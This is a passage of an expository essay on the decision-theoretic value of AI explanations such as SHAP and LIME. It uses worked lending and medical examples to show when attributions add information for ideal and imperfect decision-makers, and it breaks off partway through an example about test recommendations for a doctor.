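# Purposes of AI explanations that single-decision rational benchmarks do not credit

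## How a single-decision benchmark values an explanation

In an AI-assisted decision, a model makes a prediction about a case and a person decides what to do. For example, a radiologist may read a chest X-ray alongside a model's risk score, or a loan officer may review an application alongside a forecast of repayment. The person may follow the prediction or overrule it. Organizations often prefer this arrangement to full automation for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and they hope the pair will do better than either the person or the model alone.

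Many systems show each prediction with an explanation, meaning information about how or why the model produced it. The most common form is the feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. LIME and SHAP produce such scores for almost any kind of model. Other methods retrieve similar past cases or describe a change to the inputs that would have reversed the prediction. Explainable AI, the field that builds these methods, has produced hundreds of papers but little agreement on what an explanation is supposed to achieve.

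Statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a strict measure of an explanation's value. The measure is how much the explanation would raise the average score of an imagined decision-maker who faces one fixed decision and makes perfect use of everything on the screen. For the common kinds of explanation, this value is zero. People do sometimes decide better with explanations, so by this measure, explanations must help them only because they use the information imperfectly. Much of the dispute over explanations is about whether the measure leaves anything out.

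### The four parts of a decision problem

The calculation starts from a decision problem, which Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define for studies of how well people decide. A lender makes a convenient example. Half of its applicants would repay a loan. Each applicant's file holds two marks. The income mark, good or bad, matches what the applicant would go on to do 85% of the time, for repayers and defaulters alike. The postcode mark is noise. A model reads the file and predicts repayment whenever the income mark is good, and a feature attribution gives the income mark all the credit for the prediction and the postcode none. The decision problem then has these parts:

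- The actions, written a. The officer can grant the loan or refuse it.
- The state, s, which nobody knows when the officer acts. The applicant will repay or will default.
- The payoff, u(a, s), which scores each action in each state. Granting a loan to someone who would repay earns 1, and so does refusing someone who would default. A wrong decision earns 0.
- The joint distribution, p(v, s), which gives the probability of each signal v occurring together with each state s. A signal is anything the officer observes before acting: the features in the file (x), the prediction (ŷ), the explanation (z).

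An officer without any file can do no better than pick one action and repeat it. The best average payoff available that way is the baseline:

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

With half of applicants repaying, granting every loan earns 0.50 and so does refusing every loan.

Now give the file to an ideal Bayesian agent, one who knows the joint distribution and reads every signal perfectly. For each signal the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state, p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v), and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Averaging over all the signals that might turn up gives the rational benchmark:

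R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

For the lender, the probability of repayment after a good income mark is (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85, so the agent grants the loan. After a bad mark, the probability of default is 0.85, so the agent refuses. The postcode changes neither probability. The benchmark is therefore 0.85, and the value of the information in the file is R(V) − R(∅) = 0.35. The information gain of a single extra signal is likewise the benchmark with the signal minus the benchmark without it.

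Nobody who sees only these signals can average more than 0.85. Even the ideal agent gets 15% of applicants wrong, without any lapse of judgment. Hullman, Kale and Hartline give the example of a person who carries an umbrella because a good forecast predicted rain. That person has not decided badly if the day turns out dry, because a good decision is the best choice given the available information and the payoffs that apply.

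The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 10 on a default and gets nothing from a refusal. Even with a good income mark, granting the loan now has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 1.5, which is negative. The ideal agent therefore refuses everybody, whether or not it sees the file. The same two marks that were worth 0.35 are now worth nothing, because even an accurate signal has no value for a decision it cannot change.

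### Where the benchmark came from

These quantities came from research on charts. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) wanted to interpret experiments in which people make decisions from different visualizations of the same data. Such experiments usually rank the visualizations, but a ranking doesn't show how much the visualizations could have improved people's decisions.

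Their example is a hypothetical experiment about salting a parking lot. Failing to salt on a freezing night costs 100 points, and salting needlessly costs 10. The forecast temperature is always 5°C, and only the uncertainty around it varies. Without a chart, an ideal agent never salts and expects −7.96 points per decision. With a chart that displays the uncertainty, it expects −5.69. If the experimenter pays a dollar per trial minus a cent per point lost, reading the best chart perfectly raises the expected payment from 92.0 cents to 94.3 cents. Participants would have almost no reason to look at the chart, so if a researcher found little difference between good and bad charts, the result would mostly reflect the pay scheme. A chart that displays only the mean would not help even an ideal reader, because the mean never changes, so its failure in an experiment would have nothing to do with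 human perception.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to AI advice. Their baseline is the payoff of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Their benchmark is the payoff of an ideal agent who chooses, case by case, which of the two to follow. People can fall short of this benchmark by following the AI too often or too seldom overall (reliance loss), or by following it at a sensible rate but on the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Researchers had tended to define good reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That definition doesn't separate the two losses, and it also counts bad luck as poor reliance.

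Studies of explanations needed a benchmark of this kind. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's automated update, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. In that dataset, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This comparison is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, so the association does not establish that the explanations caused the gains.

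Neither average is reported with the largest effect that was possible, so a small effect might mean that the explanation was poor, that participants were already using nearly all the information available, or that the task left little room for any information to matter. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on this work, Jessica Hullman writes that after a disappointing study, researchers could not tell whether to blame the explanation or the task. Many experiments could not even support the conclusion that people had decided badly. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, Hullman, Kale and Hartline found only 10 that had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a rational agent to identify the right choice.

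### Why the ideal agent gains nothing

With the yardstick in hand, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, asked what an explanation adds to the benchmark. They considered any explanation that a fixed procedure computes from the case's features and the model's prediction, z = E(x, ŷ). LIME and SHAP scores fit this description, and so do many other methods. Their central result is an equality:

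R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ)

An ideal agent who has the features and the prediction scores exactly as well without the explanation as with it.

The proof rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone could produce B from A, with or without adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the state. For example, a photocopy is a garbling of the original page, whether the copy is sharp or smudged. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), B is a garbling of A exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior beliefs and any payoffs, likes A at least as much as B.

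Hullman, Guo and Ustun apply the theorem in both directions. Start with the features and the prediction. Anyone who holds these can run the explanation method and obtain the full bundle of features, prediction and explanation. In symbols,

p(x, ŷ, z | s) = 1[z = E(x, ŷ)] · p(x, ŷ | s)

where the bracketed term equals 1 if z is the explanation that the method produces and 0 otherwise. The state does not appear in that term, so running the method requires no knowledge of whether the applicant will repay. The bundle is therefore a garbling of the features and prediction, and cannot be worth more than they are. Going the other way is easier still: throw the explanation away. Summing the left-hand side over z gives back p(x, ŷ | s), so the features and prediction cannot be worth more than the bundle either. Each benchmark is at least as high as the other, and they must be equal.

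The lender's case illustrates this without the theorem. The ideal agent sees a good income mark and already knows that it means an 85% chance of repayment. The agent then receives an attribution that puts all the weight on income and none on postcode. Because the agent could have computed that attribution, the probability of repayment given everything on the screen is still 85%. The agent takes the same action, so the benchmark remains 0.85.

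Blackwell's theorem covers every payoff, so the explanation's information gain remains zero however much the lender's mistakes cost. Making a default ten or a hundred times as expensive would change the value of the file but not that gain.

The same argument applies to the prediction itself. If the model computed ŷ from x alone, then ŷ is a garbling of x, and an ideal agent with the features gains nothing from the model, so R(X ∪ Ŷ) = R(X). Yet hardly anyone thinks predictive models are useless to loan officers or doctors. The gain is zero because of how much the ideal agent already knows and sees, under assumptions that real decision-makers seldom meet, so a zero gain does not count against explanations in particular.

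### What people gain

Real officers are not ideal agents. Suppose a lender runs an experiment in which one group of officers sees the file and the prediction, and another also sees the attribution.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rational benchmark | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Officers' average payoff | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Behavioral loss | 0.13 | 0.09 |

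Behavioral loss is the gap between the benchmark and what people achieve with the same signals. By definition, any change in people's payoff equals the information gain minus the change in behavioral loss. The officers' payoff rises by 0.04 and the information gain is zero, so the whole improvement comes from a fall in behavioral loss, from 0.13 to 0.09. Splitting the change this way also puts it in proportion, because the gain of 0.04 closes nearly a third of the officers' original gap to the best possible performance.

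In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) independently developed a similar decomposition for AI advice in general. They write its benefit as the marginal value of the AI's information, beyond what the person already knows, minus a penalty for imperfect use, which can exceed that value. For example, a doctor may treat a model's recommendation as fresh evidence when the model has used the same test results the doctor has just read, and so count those results twice. An ideal agent never does worse by receiving a signal because it can always ignore it, but people can do worse, and an explanation may also raise their behavioral loss instead of lowering it.

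Behavioral loss can arise at any step between opening the file and making the decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline distinguish four sources, each of which could plausibly affect a loan officer. The officer may start with a wrong estimate of how many applicants default (prior loss), misread a mark (receiver loss), or read both marks correctly but let the postcode sway the estimate (updating loss). An officer who rightly thinks repayment is likely may still refuse the loan through fatigue or a slip (optimization loss). An attribution that gives the postcode a weight of zero seems most likely to help an officer who is swayed by the postcode, and would do little for one who is tired.

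Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect agent whom an explanation could help. The "misinformed" agent works, in effect, from a blurred version of the features. This agent may find it easier to estimate the probability of repayment from the prediction and its explanation than from the raw file. The "misoptimizing" agent has the right probabilities but chooses erratically among the actions, for lack of time or attention. This agent can use the explanation to check the model. A loan officer who believes that income matters, and sees that the prediction depends on it, has some reason to trust and rely on the prediction in this case.

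Both routes require the officer to have prior knowledge. A person who knows neither how income relates to repayment nor how often the model is right cannot tell a sensible attribution from a foolish one. That person would need an explanation that gives information directly about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman remarks in her post that researchers often leave uncertainty estimates out of explainable AI altogether, which she finds ironic.

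### Measuring the room for improvement

The framework still credits explanations with helping people use information that is already in front of them. Hullman and colleagues propose a way to measure, before anyone runs a user study, how much explanations could help in this way. Their measure, the theoretic value of explanation, is R(X) − R(∅), the ideal agent's payoff with the case's features minus its payoff without them. The explanation itself does not appear in the formula because an explanation of this kind can only help people draw out what the features contain, so the value of the features limits how much it can add. For the lender, the figure is 0.35. For the lender who loses 10 on every default, it is zero, so a trial of explanations there would be a poor test of any method.

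A second measure accounts for what people already know. It is how much the features would add for an ideal agent who has only the human's judgment of each case, R(Ŷᴴ ∪ X) − R(Ŷᴴ), where Ŷᴴ stands for the human judgments. Hullman and colleagues try both measures on house prices, with three features: the year a house was built, its number of bedrooms and its building material. Knowing the features improves the ideal agent's mean absolute percentage error by 24.2% over knowing only the general distribution of prices. When the agent already has human price estimates, adding the features improves it by only 9%. People had evidently absorbed much of the information in the features, so an explanation of how those features relate to price would have less to add.

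The researchers would run the experiment only after both checks. They would then measure the behavioral value of explanation, which is the difference in people's average payoff with and without it (0.04 for the loan officers). This number can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people start out below the baseline. If the officers had scored 0.45 without an explanation, which is less than they would have scored by granting every loan, and 0.82 with one, they would have gained 0.37 on a task whose features are worth 0.35.

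The approach has produced at least one better explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much decision-relevant information a model's predictions add to what people's own decisions reveal, then adapted SHAP to show which features drive that extra value in a given case. Participants who saw the new display together with ordinary SHAP scores reduced their errors, relative to deciding without AI, by more than participants who saw SHAP scores alone or no explanation. This is good evidence that a theory in which explanations add no information can still help people design useful explanations, though it comes from one experiment with crowdworkers.

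The benchmark measures only information about the state, which in the lender's problem is whether an applicant will repay. Information about the model has no value unless it improves the lending decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) instead counts an explanation as informative if it adds substantially to what a reader who has seen the prediction knows about the model's decision function. The paper finds that, under weak assumptions about the model, common methods fail this test as well, and that they pass only if the reader also knows something like how simple or how stable the model is. Still, the test shows that an explanation can inform people about the model as well as the state, and a person may want to know about the model for reasons that have little to do with the case at hand.

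Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that their framework fits some decisions badly, including bets on novel ventures for which past data are a poor guide, but maintain that it extends to uses such as debugging a model. Critics object more broadly that a single decision is too small a unit. The payoff from one loan decision does not reflect that a loan officer may learn over a year of explanations which marks matter, or notice that the model has gone wrong. Nor does it reflect that a refused applicant may use an explanation to contest the refusal or hold the lender to account.

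## What the zero-value result assumes

The equality R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ) is a theorem, so anyone who believes that explanations have further value must either reject one of its assumptions or argue that it describes the wrong problem. There are seven assumptions, and each purpose that people claim for explanations needs at least one of them relaxed:

- The explanation depends only on this case's features and the prediction. Debugging a model, auditing it and advising applicants on how to get a different decision all treat an explanation as evidence about the model, so they need this relaxed.
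- The agent sees all the features. A doctor may have ten minutes for a record that a model has read in full. An explanation can inform the doctor about the patient only if the doctor has missed something.
- The agent knows the joint distribution. Such an agent has nothing to learn about which features matter, and needs no warning that conditions have changed.
- There is one decision. An officer who learns from explanations collects the benefit on later applications, as does a team that repairs a faulty model.
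- One agent acts. When a refused applicant contests a decision or a regulator investigates a lender, someone other than the officer uses the explanation.
- The payoff counts only the action and the state. If a lender owes applicants its reasons whatever they do next, then giving reasons has a value that u(a, s) leaves out.
- Computing is free. The proof lets the agent run the explanation method unaided. Saving people effort, perhaps the most ordinary purpose of an explanation, matters only if effort costs something.

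Relaxing one assumption may not change the result. Suppose an officer decides a thousand applications instead of one, but knows the joint distribution and the model. The officer could have computed all the explanations, so they are still worth nothing. An officer can learn from them only when missing some information to begin with. A regulator who already holds the model and all the files also gains nothing from the lender's explanations, unless computing them takes significant resources. Widening the payoff, however, is enough to overturn the result. Blackwell's theorem ranks signals by the actions they support, so it doesn't apply to a payoff that an applicant gets simply from receiving reasons.

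### Explanations depend on the whole model

A feature attribution describes one prediction for one case, but the common methods cannot produce it from that case alone. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, such as a text with random words deleted. LIME runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. One of the paper's timing tests used 5,000 copies, so a single explanation summarized the model's behavior on 5,000 generated inputs.

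Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to how much each one changes the model's output. For a file with two marks, the score for income is

φ(income) = ½ [v(income) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(postcode)]

Here v is the model's average output when the named marks keep their values and the remaining marks take values from other applicants' files. Counterfactual methods, which search for a change that would reverse the prediction, also have to run the model on files other than the applicant's.

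The lender's example makes the consequence plain. Suppose the lender might be using either of two models. The income model predicts repayment whenever the income mark is good, and the postcode model predicts repayment whenever the postcode mark is good. An applicant arrives with two good marks. If each mark is good in half of all files, independently of the other, and a prediction of repayment counts as 1, the officer sees the following:

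| For a file with two good marks | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Will repay | Will repay |
| SHAP score for income | +0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP score for postcode | 0 | +0.5 |
| Change that would reverse the prediction | A bad income mark | A bad postcode mark |

Both columns have the same file x and prediction ŷ but different explanations, so the explanation z cannot depend on the file and prediction alone. It must also depend on the model M, so z = E(x, ŷ, M).

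Hullman and colleagues write an explanation as z = E(x, ŷ), a function of the features x and the prediction ŷ, because they fix one model in advance. The model is then a constant in the procedure E, so an agent who knows the procedure also knows the model. In their house-price demonstration, which used one model and simulated human estimates, SHAP scores added no value beyond that of the features, as the theorem requires. The assumption that the agent knows the model fails for most loan officers and nearly all applicants, who don't know which model is running.

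Real models also diverge in this way. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets. Among models that made the same predictions, the SHAP rankings of the features differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5) in 35.4% of comparisons. The disagreement was mainly between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's value and weight, whereas a tree can respond to combinations of features. Thackshanaramana gives the example of two models that both rate a defendant high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. The models had to match only on the yes-or-no prediction, so some may have differed in the probabilities behind it. An officer who saw those probabilities could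 have told such models apart without an explanation.

Lenders have a commercial reason to care how much explanations reveal about their models. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists trade-secret protection among the attractions of explanations that highlight a few features, because a firm can give them without disclosing its model. It also warns that giving people many varied explanations will eventually risk revealing the whole model. This risk exists only because applicants cannot work out the explanations from their own files and the lender's decisions.

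Even so, an explanation can depend on the whole model and reveal little about it. The officer in the example has only two models to tell apart. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately flexible models, such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The paper adds that for a definite question about a model, running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can work better than many attribution methods.

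The choice of inputs also causes problems. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a simple approximation like LIME's can vary wildly with the range of inputs it covers, even for the same model and case. Common versions of SHAP combine data from different people, which can produce impossible applicants. If good incomes and good postcodes always went together, the lender's two models would agree on every real applicant, and their SHAP scores would differ only because of invented applicants with one but not the other. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that explanations built from such data are often incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive features. Using only realistic inputs does not fully solve the problem. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) find that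 existing methods for doing this depend too heavily on the distribution of the data and can also mislead.

### When knowing about the model helps with the case

An officer who learns which model is running has learned something, but the payoff depends on whether the applicant repays. To see when the one bears on the other, write θ for the way features relate to outcomes among the lender's applicants. Assume that the model reads nothing outside the file and that its training data did not include this applicant. Then for an agent who knows θ and the file, the model is no further evidence about repayment:

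p(s | x, θ, M) = p(s | x, θ)

An agent who knows θ therefore gains nothing from the explanation, however much it reveals about the model. An agent who knows M gains nothing either, because it can compute the explanation from M and the file. This holds even if the agent is ignorant of θ. The model may be good evidence about which features matter, but the agent already has that evidence. If the agent knows neither, its probability of repayment is an average over the possible values of θ:

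p(s | x, ŷ, z) = Σ_θ p(s | x, θ) p(θ | x, ŷ, z)

The explanation can change this average through the last term, the probability of each θ. The explanation is evidence about the model, and the model is evidence about θ because it was trained to fit past outcomes.

| | Agent knows the model | Agent does not know the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent knows how features relate to outcomes** | Zero gain. The agent can compute the explanation, and the file already settles the probability of repayment. | Zero gain. The explanation is news about the model, but the file already settles the probability of repayment. |
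| **Agent does not know how features relate to outcomes** | Zero gain. The agent can compute the explanation, and has already learned whatever the model can teach about the features. | Possible gain. The explanation is evidence about the model, and the model is evidence about which features matter. |

The gain in the last cell is possible but not guaranteed, and the simplest example yields none. Suppose the lender opens in a new region where one mark matches the outcome 85% of the time and the other is noise, and the officer doesn't know which is which. The lender has trained its model on local loans, and training always finds the right mark. When an applicant has two good marks, the attribution shows the officer which one matters, but the probability of repayment is 85% either way, so the decision stays the same. When the marks disagree, the officer can tell from the prediction alone which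 one the model follows. In both cases the officer learns which mark predicts repayment in the region, which may help later but doesn't improve the decision on the present application.

The attribution can help now only if the marks differ in strength. Suppose the income mark matches the outcome 85% of the time in regions where income matters, but the postcode mark matches it only 60% of the time in regions where postcode matters. The officer considers the two kinds of region equally likely. A repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 3 and a refusal earns nothing, so the officer should grant a loan only if the probability of repayment exceeds 75%. For an applicant with two good marks, the officer estimates that probability as (0.85 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.725 and refuses. If the attribution credits income, the probability rises to 0.85, and granting the loan has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 =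 0.40. If it credits postcode, the probability falls to 0.60 and the officer still refuses. The explanation is therefore worth 0.20, on average, for each file with two good marks. It is worth nothing for any other file, because two bad marks always lead to a refusal, and when the marks disagree the prediction already shows which one the model uses. About a quarter of files have two good marks, so the average gain is 0.05 per application.

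This gain depends on the officer already knowing that income is the stronger guide where it matters. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar conclusion with causal diagrams. They prove that an explanation derived only from the model can improve people's understanding of the model. But once people have seen the prediction, it cannot improve their understanding of the true outcome, or of whether the model has erred, unless they bring some intuition about the task. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who reads no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters with the sports category, but not whether the link makes sense. The officer facing two equally strong marks is in a similar position.

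The gain also depends on training having found the right mark. If the probability of that is r, an attribution that credits income raises the officer's estimated probability of repayment to 0.60 + 0.25r, which exceeds 75% only if r is above 0.6. Below that, the explanation cannot change the decision and is worth nothing. Real attributions may often be weak evidence of this sort. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports training a series of models on features such as credit history and delinquencies. All had low error, but their SHAP scores differed, sometimes even in which feature ranked as more important. An officer who sees the ranking from one such model learns less about borrowers than the model's accuracy suggests.

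Chen and colleagues discuss a real case that may belong in the last cell, from research on fake hotel reviews. One explanation highlighted "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. Crowdworkers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay are less likely to give details such as the street or neighborhood. The highlight looks like a mistake, but a reader who works out the reason for it has learned something true about fake reviews in that dataset.

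### Hidden inputs and unknown models

An explanation can also inform an ideal agent by revealing inputs that the agent cannot see. Suppose a model predicts repayment if either the income mark or a mark for past repayments is good, and the officer sees the prediction without the file. The officer cannot tell from a prediction of repayment whether one mark is good or both. SHAP gives the marks equal positive scores if both are good, and gives the bad one a negative score if only one is. If both marks help predict repayment, an applicant with two good marks is more likely to repay than an applicant with one, so the officer has learned something about the applicant. In Hullman and colleagues' house-price demonstration, SHAP scores also had value for an agent who had the model's prediction but not the features.

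This can happen by accident in an experiment. Hullman and colleagues describe a researcher who has too few X-rays to estimate the joint distribution, so groups similar images and shows participants a composite of each group. If the model and the explanation method still use the original images, their output is no longer a garbling of what participants see, and it may help even an ideal agent beat the intended benchmark.

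The assumption concerns only the features the model reads. An officer who also knows something the model doesn't, perhaps from meeting the applicant, can still compute the explanation from the file, so the explanation adds nothing. The AI's value depends on whether it supplies something the person lacks. Amin and colleagues point out that a signal may be useful to a novice but almost useless to an expert, and that a model may become more accurate by getting better at what the expert already knows. A signal can also be more useful combined with the person's own knowledge than by itself. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the model with more information beyond what people's own decisions revealed also produced the larger improvement over people working alone.

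An explanation can also have value when the unknown state is a fact about the model. Suppose a lender uses one of two models, and both would refuse an applicant with two bad marks. The applicant has time to improve one mark before reapplying, and scores 1 if the model then approves. If both models are equally likely, the applicant can only guess which mark to improve, and the expected score is 0.5. An attribution that assigns the refusal entirely to income raises the expected score to 1, an information gain of 0.5, because the unknown state is now how the model will respond to a different file.

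Many people who receive explanations have an interest of this kind. Chen and colleagues suggest that loan applicants and defendants may care more about the model and its errors than about the true outcome, since they want to know how to appeal. Auditors want to know whether the model complies with the law. Hullman and colleagues include such uses in their framework. In their version of the applicant's problem, the state is the gap between the prediction the applicant wants and the one an altered file would receive. In a demonstration of auditing, they treat a model's training history as the state.

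However, these examples need a broader definition of explanation than the zero-value result uses. An explanation that depended only on the features and prediction would be a garbling of them, so it would have no value to an ideal applicant or auditor. The explanations in these examples have value because they also depend on the model, which the applicant or auditor doesn't know.

### Three imperfect agents

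Hullman and colleagues instead account for most of the everyday benefit of explanations by relaxing the assumptions about the agent, who may be misinformed, misoptimizing or uninformed. They keep all the assumptions about the signals.

The misinformed agent's probability estimates contain random errors, which an explanation may reduce. Suppose the errors in a loan officer's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.35 with the file and 0.20 with the attribution. After a good income mark, the true probability of repayment is 0.85, so the officer wrongly refuses the loan whenever the error pushes the estimate below 0.5. This happens 16% of the time with the file and 4% with the attribution. After a bad mark, the officer wrongly approves the loan at the same rates. If correct decisions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the officer's average payoff rises from 0.74 to 0.82, while the benchmark stays at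 0.85. Hullman and colleagues suggest that such an agent may accept whatever the explanation implies unless it plainly contradicts the agent's existing beliefs, so a poor explanation could worsen decisions as much as a good one improves them.

The misoptimizing agent favors the better action but doesn't always take it. When the two actions have expected payoffs of 0.85 and 0.15, an agent following the simplest version of Hullman and colleagues' rule picks the better one 67% of the time and earns 0.62 on average. The average rises to 0.82 if the agent checks the explanation against its own beliefs, judges the prediction 85% likely to be right, follows it 85% of the time and otherwise chooses as before. People seem to make such checks. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants agreed with a prediction more often when the explanation matched their intuitions, though more agreement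 doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

The uninformed agent has no prior knowledge to check an attribution against, so only a direct statement about the state could help, such as "the prediction is 85% likely to be correct."

Distinctions from Wu and colleagues' work on charts explain why these improvements count as a fall in behavioral loss even though the agents have plainly learned something. Information loss occurs when a display leaves out something that even an ideal reader would need. Belief loss occurs when people respond the same way to cases that the display distinguishes. Optimization loss occurs when people respond differently to those cases but choose the wrong actions. An officer who granted loans only to applicants with bad income marks would have only optimization loss, because reversing the officer's decisions would score 0.85.

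Under the original assumptions, leaving out the explanation causes no information loss, so any improvement from adding it must be a reduction in behavioral loss. This includes the uninformed agent's improvement, because an ideal agent who knows the joint distribution can calculate the 85% from the file.

For the uninformed agent, though, this depends on how much knowledge the benchmark assumes. In their paper on experiments, Hullman and colleagues allow for experiments that cannot convey the full joint distribution to participants. The benchmark is then a rational agent with the same approximation to that distribution as the participants, such as a sample of past cases with known outcomes. That agent may be unsure which features matter. If it also doesn't know the model, it is in the last cell of the table, where an explanation can raise the benchmark.

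## Learning across many decisions

An explanation that leaves today's decision unchanged can still improve later ones. For a loan officer who doesn't yet know which applicant features matter, an attribution showing that the AI's prediction for one applicant relied on income is evidence that income predicts repayment. The officer can use that evidence to assess the next applicant, even without the AI.

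Hullman and colleagues exclude learning from their framework. Their ideal agent already knows the joint distribution, and their analysis of user studies treats trial order as a confounding factor to control for when estimating an explanation's behavioral value. But learning would appear as an effect of trial order. If explanations helped people more on their fortieth case than on their first, a single average would hide the difference. The behavioral value also covers only cases where people have the AI, so it misses any skill they keep without it.

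### What one explanation is worth later

In the lender's new region, one mark matches repayment 85% of the time, the other is noise, and the officer thinks income and postcode are equally likely to be the useful mark. Training is now less reliable, so the model has a 0.9 chance of following the right mark. Half of applicants would repay, and a correct decision earns 1.

The first applicant has two good marks, so the officer grants the loan whichever mark matters. The attribution points to income, which does not change the decision on this application but leaves the officer 90% sure that income is the mark that matters.

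The next morning the AI is down. The marks agree in half of the files, and the officer decides those correctly 85% of the time. The marks conflict in the other half, where an officer who has not seen the attribution can only guess, so average accuracy is (0.85 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.675. An officer who has seen it follows income, and is right on the conflicting files with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. The average rises to 0.815, so one explanation has added 0.14 to the expected payoff of every application the officer later decides alone.

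This is an information gain in the strict sense. The officer in the example reads every signal perfectly, so there is no behavioral loss to reduce. The explanation has value because the unknown state now includes which mark matters, and the payoff now includes later decisions.

However, this gain shrinks quickly because the officer also learns from the predictions. The marks conflict in half of all files, and in those files the officer learns as much from the prediction alone as from the attribution. After n applications with predictions on the screen, the chance that the officer has not yet seen a conflict is (1/2)ⁿ, so explanations are expected to add 0.14 × (1/2)ⁿ to later accuracy. That is 0.07 after one application and 0.004 after five. As long as the AI keeps running, explanations add nothing, because the officer can follow the prediction whenever the marks conflict.

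Repayment records also teach. When the marks agree, the outcome says nothing about which one matters. When they conflict, the mark that turned out to match is the useful one with probability 0.85. If r is the probability that the officer follows the right mark, later unaided accuracy is 0.5 + 0.35r:

| What the officer has learned from | Chance of following the right mark | Later accuracy without the AI |
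|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| One outcome where the marks conflicted | 0.85 | 0.798 |
| One attribution, or one prediction where the marks conflicted | 0.90 | 0.815 |
| Three outcomes where the marks conflicted | 0.94 | 0.829 |

An officer who has seen three such outcomes does better than one who relies on the attribution, and adding the attribution at that point raises accuracy by less than 0.01.

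Explanations are more useful in real lending than in this example, because loans take years to default, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and files are longer. If a file had ten marks and the model followed one of them, an attribution would identify that mark on the first application. An officer who saw only predictions would need about seven applications for a 90% chance of isolating it, because each prediction rules out only the marks that point the other way, about half of those remaining. People therefore learn the most from explanations when cases are complicated, outcomes are slow or hidden, and they will at some point have to decide without the AI.

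Attributions can also mislead. In the example, there is a one in ten chance that the model has learned to follow the noise. An officer who believes the attribution in that case has a later accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.675 for an officer who learned nothing. An attribution may also misdescribe the model. If only 80% of attributions name the mark the model follows, the officer's chance of following the right mark falls from 0.90 to 0.74, and later accuracy falls to 0.759. A prediction on a file with conflicting marks does not carry this risk of misdescription, because it shows directly which mark the model followed.

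### Paying for learning with worse decisions now

The attribution in the example cost the officer nothing on the first application. Teaching often does have a cost, because the information from which people would eventually learn most may be information that they currently misread. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model this choice for an algorithm that recommends tests to a doctor. A patient's true risk is a weighted sum of test results, and the doctor has weights of their own, some of them wrong. The results are independent of each other, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. If aᵢ is the true weight of test i and hᵢ is the doctor's, the doctor's mean squared error is

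Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests shown + Σ aᵢ² over the tests left out

Showing a test exposes the patient to the doctor's misjudgment of it, and leaving it out loses all the information it carries. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if shown | Error if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Test 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
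| Test 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should recommend tests 2 and 3, for a total error of 0.0925. Although test 1 is the most informative, adding it would raise the error to 0.2525 because the doctor badly overrates it.

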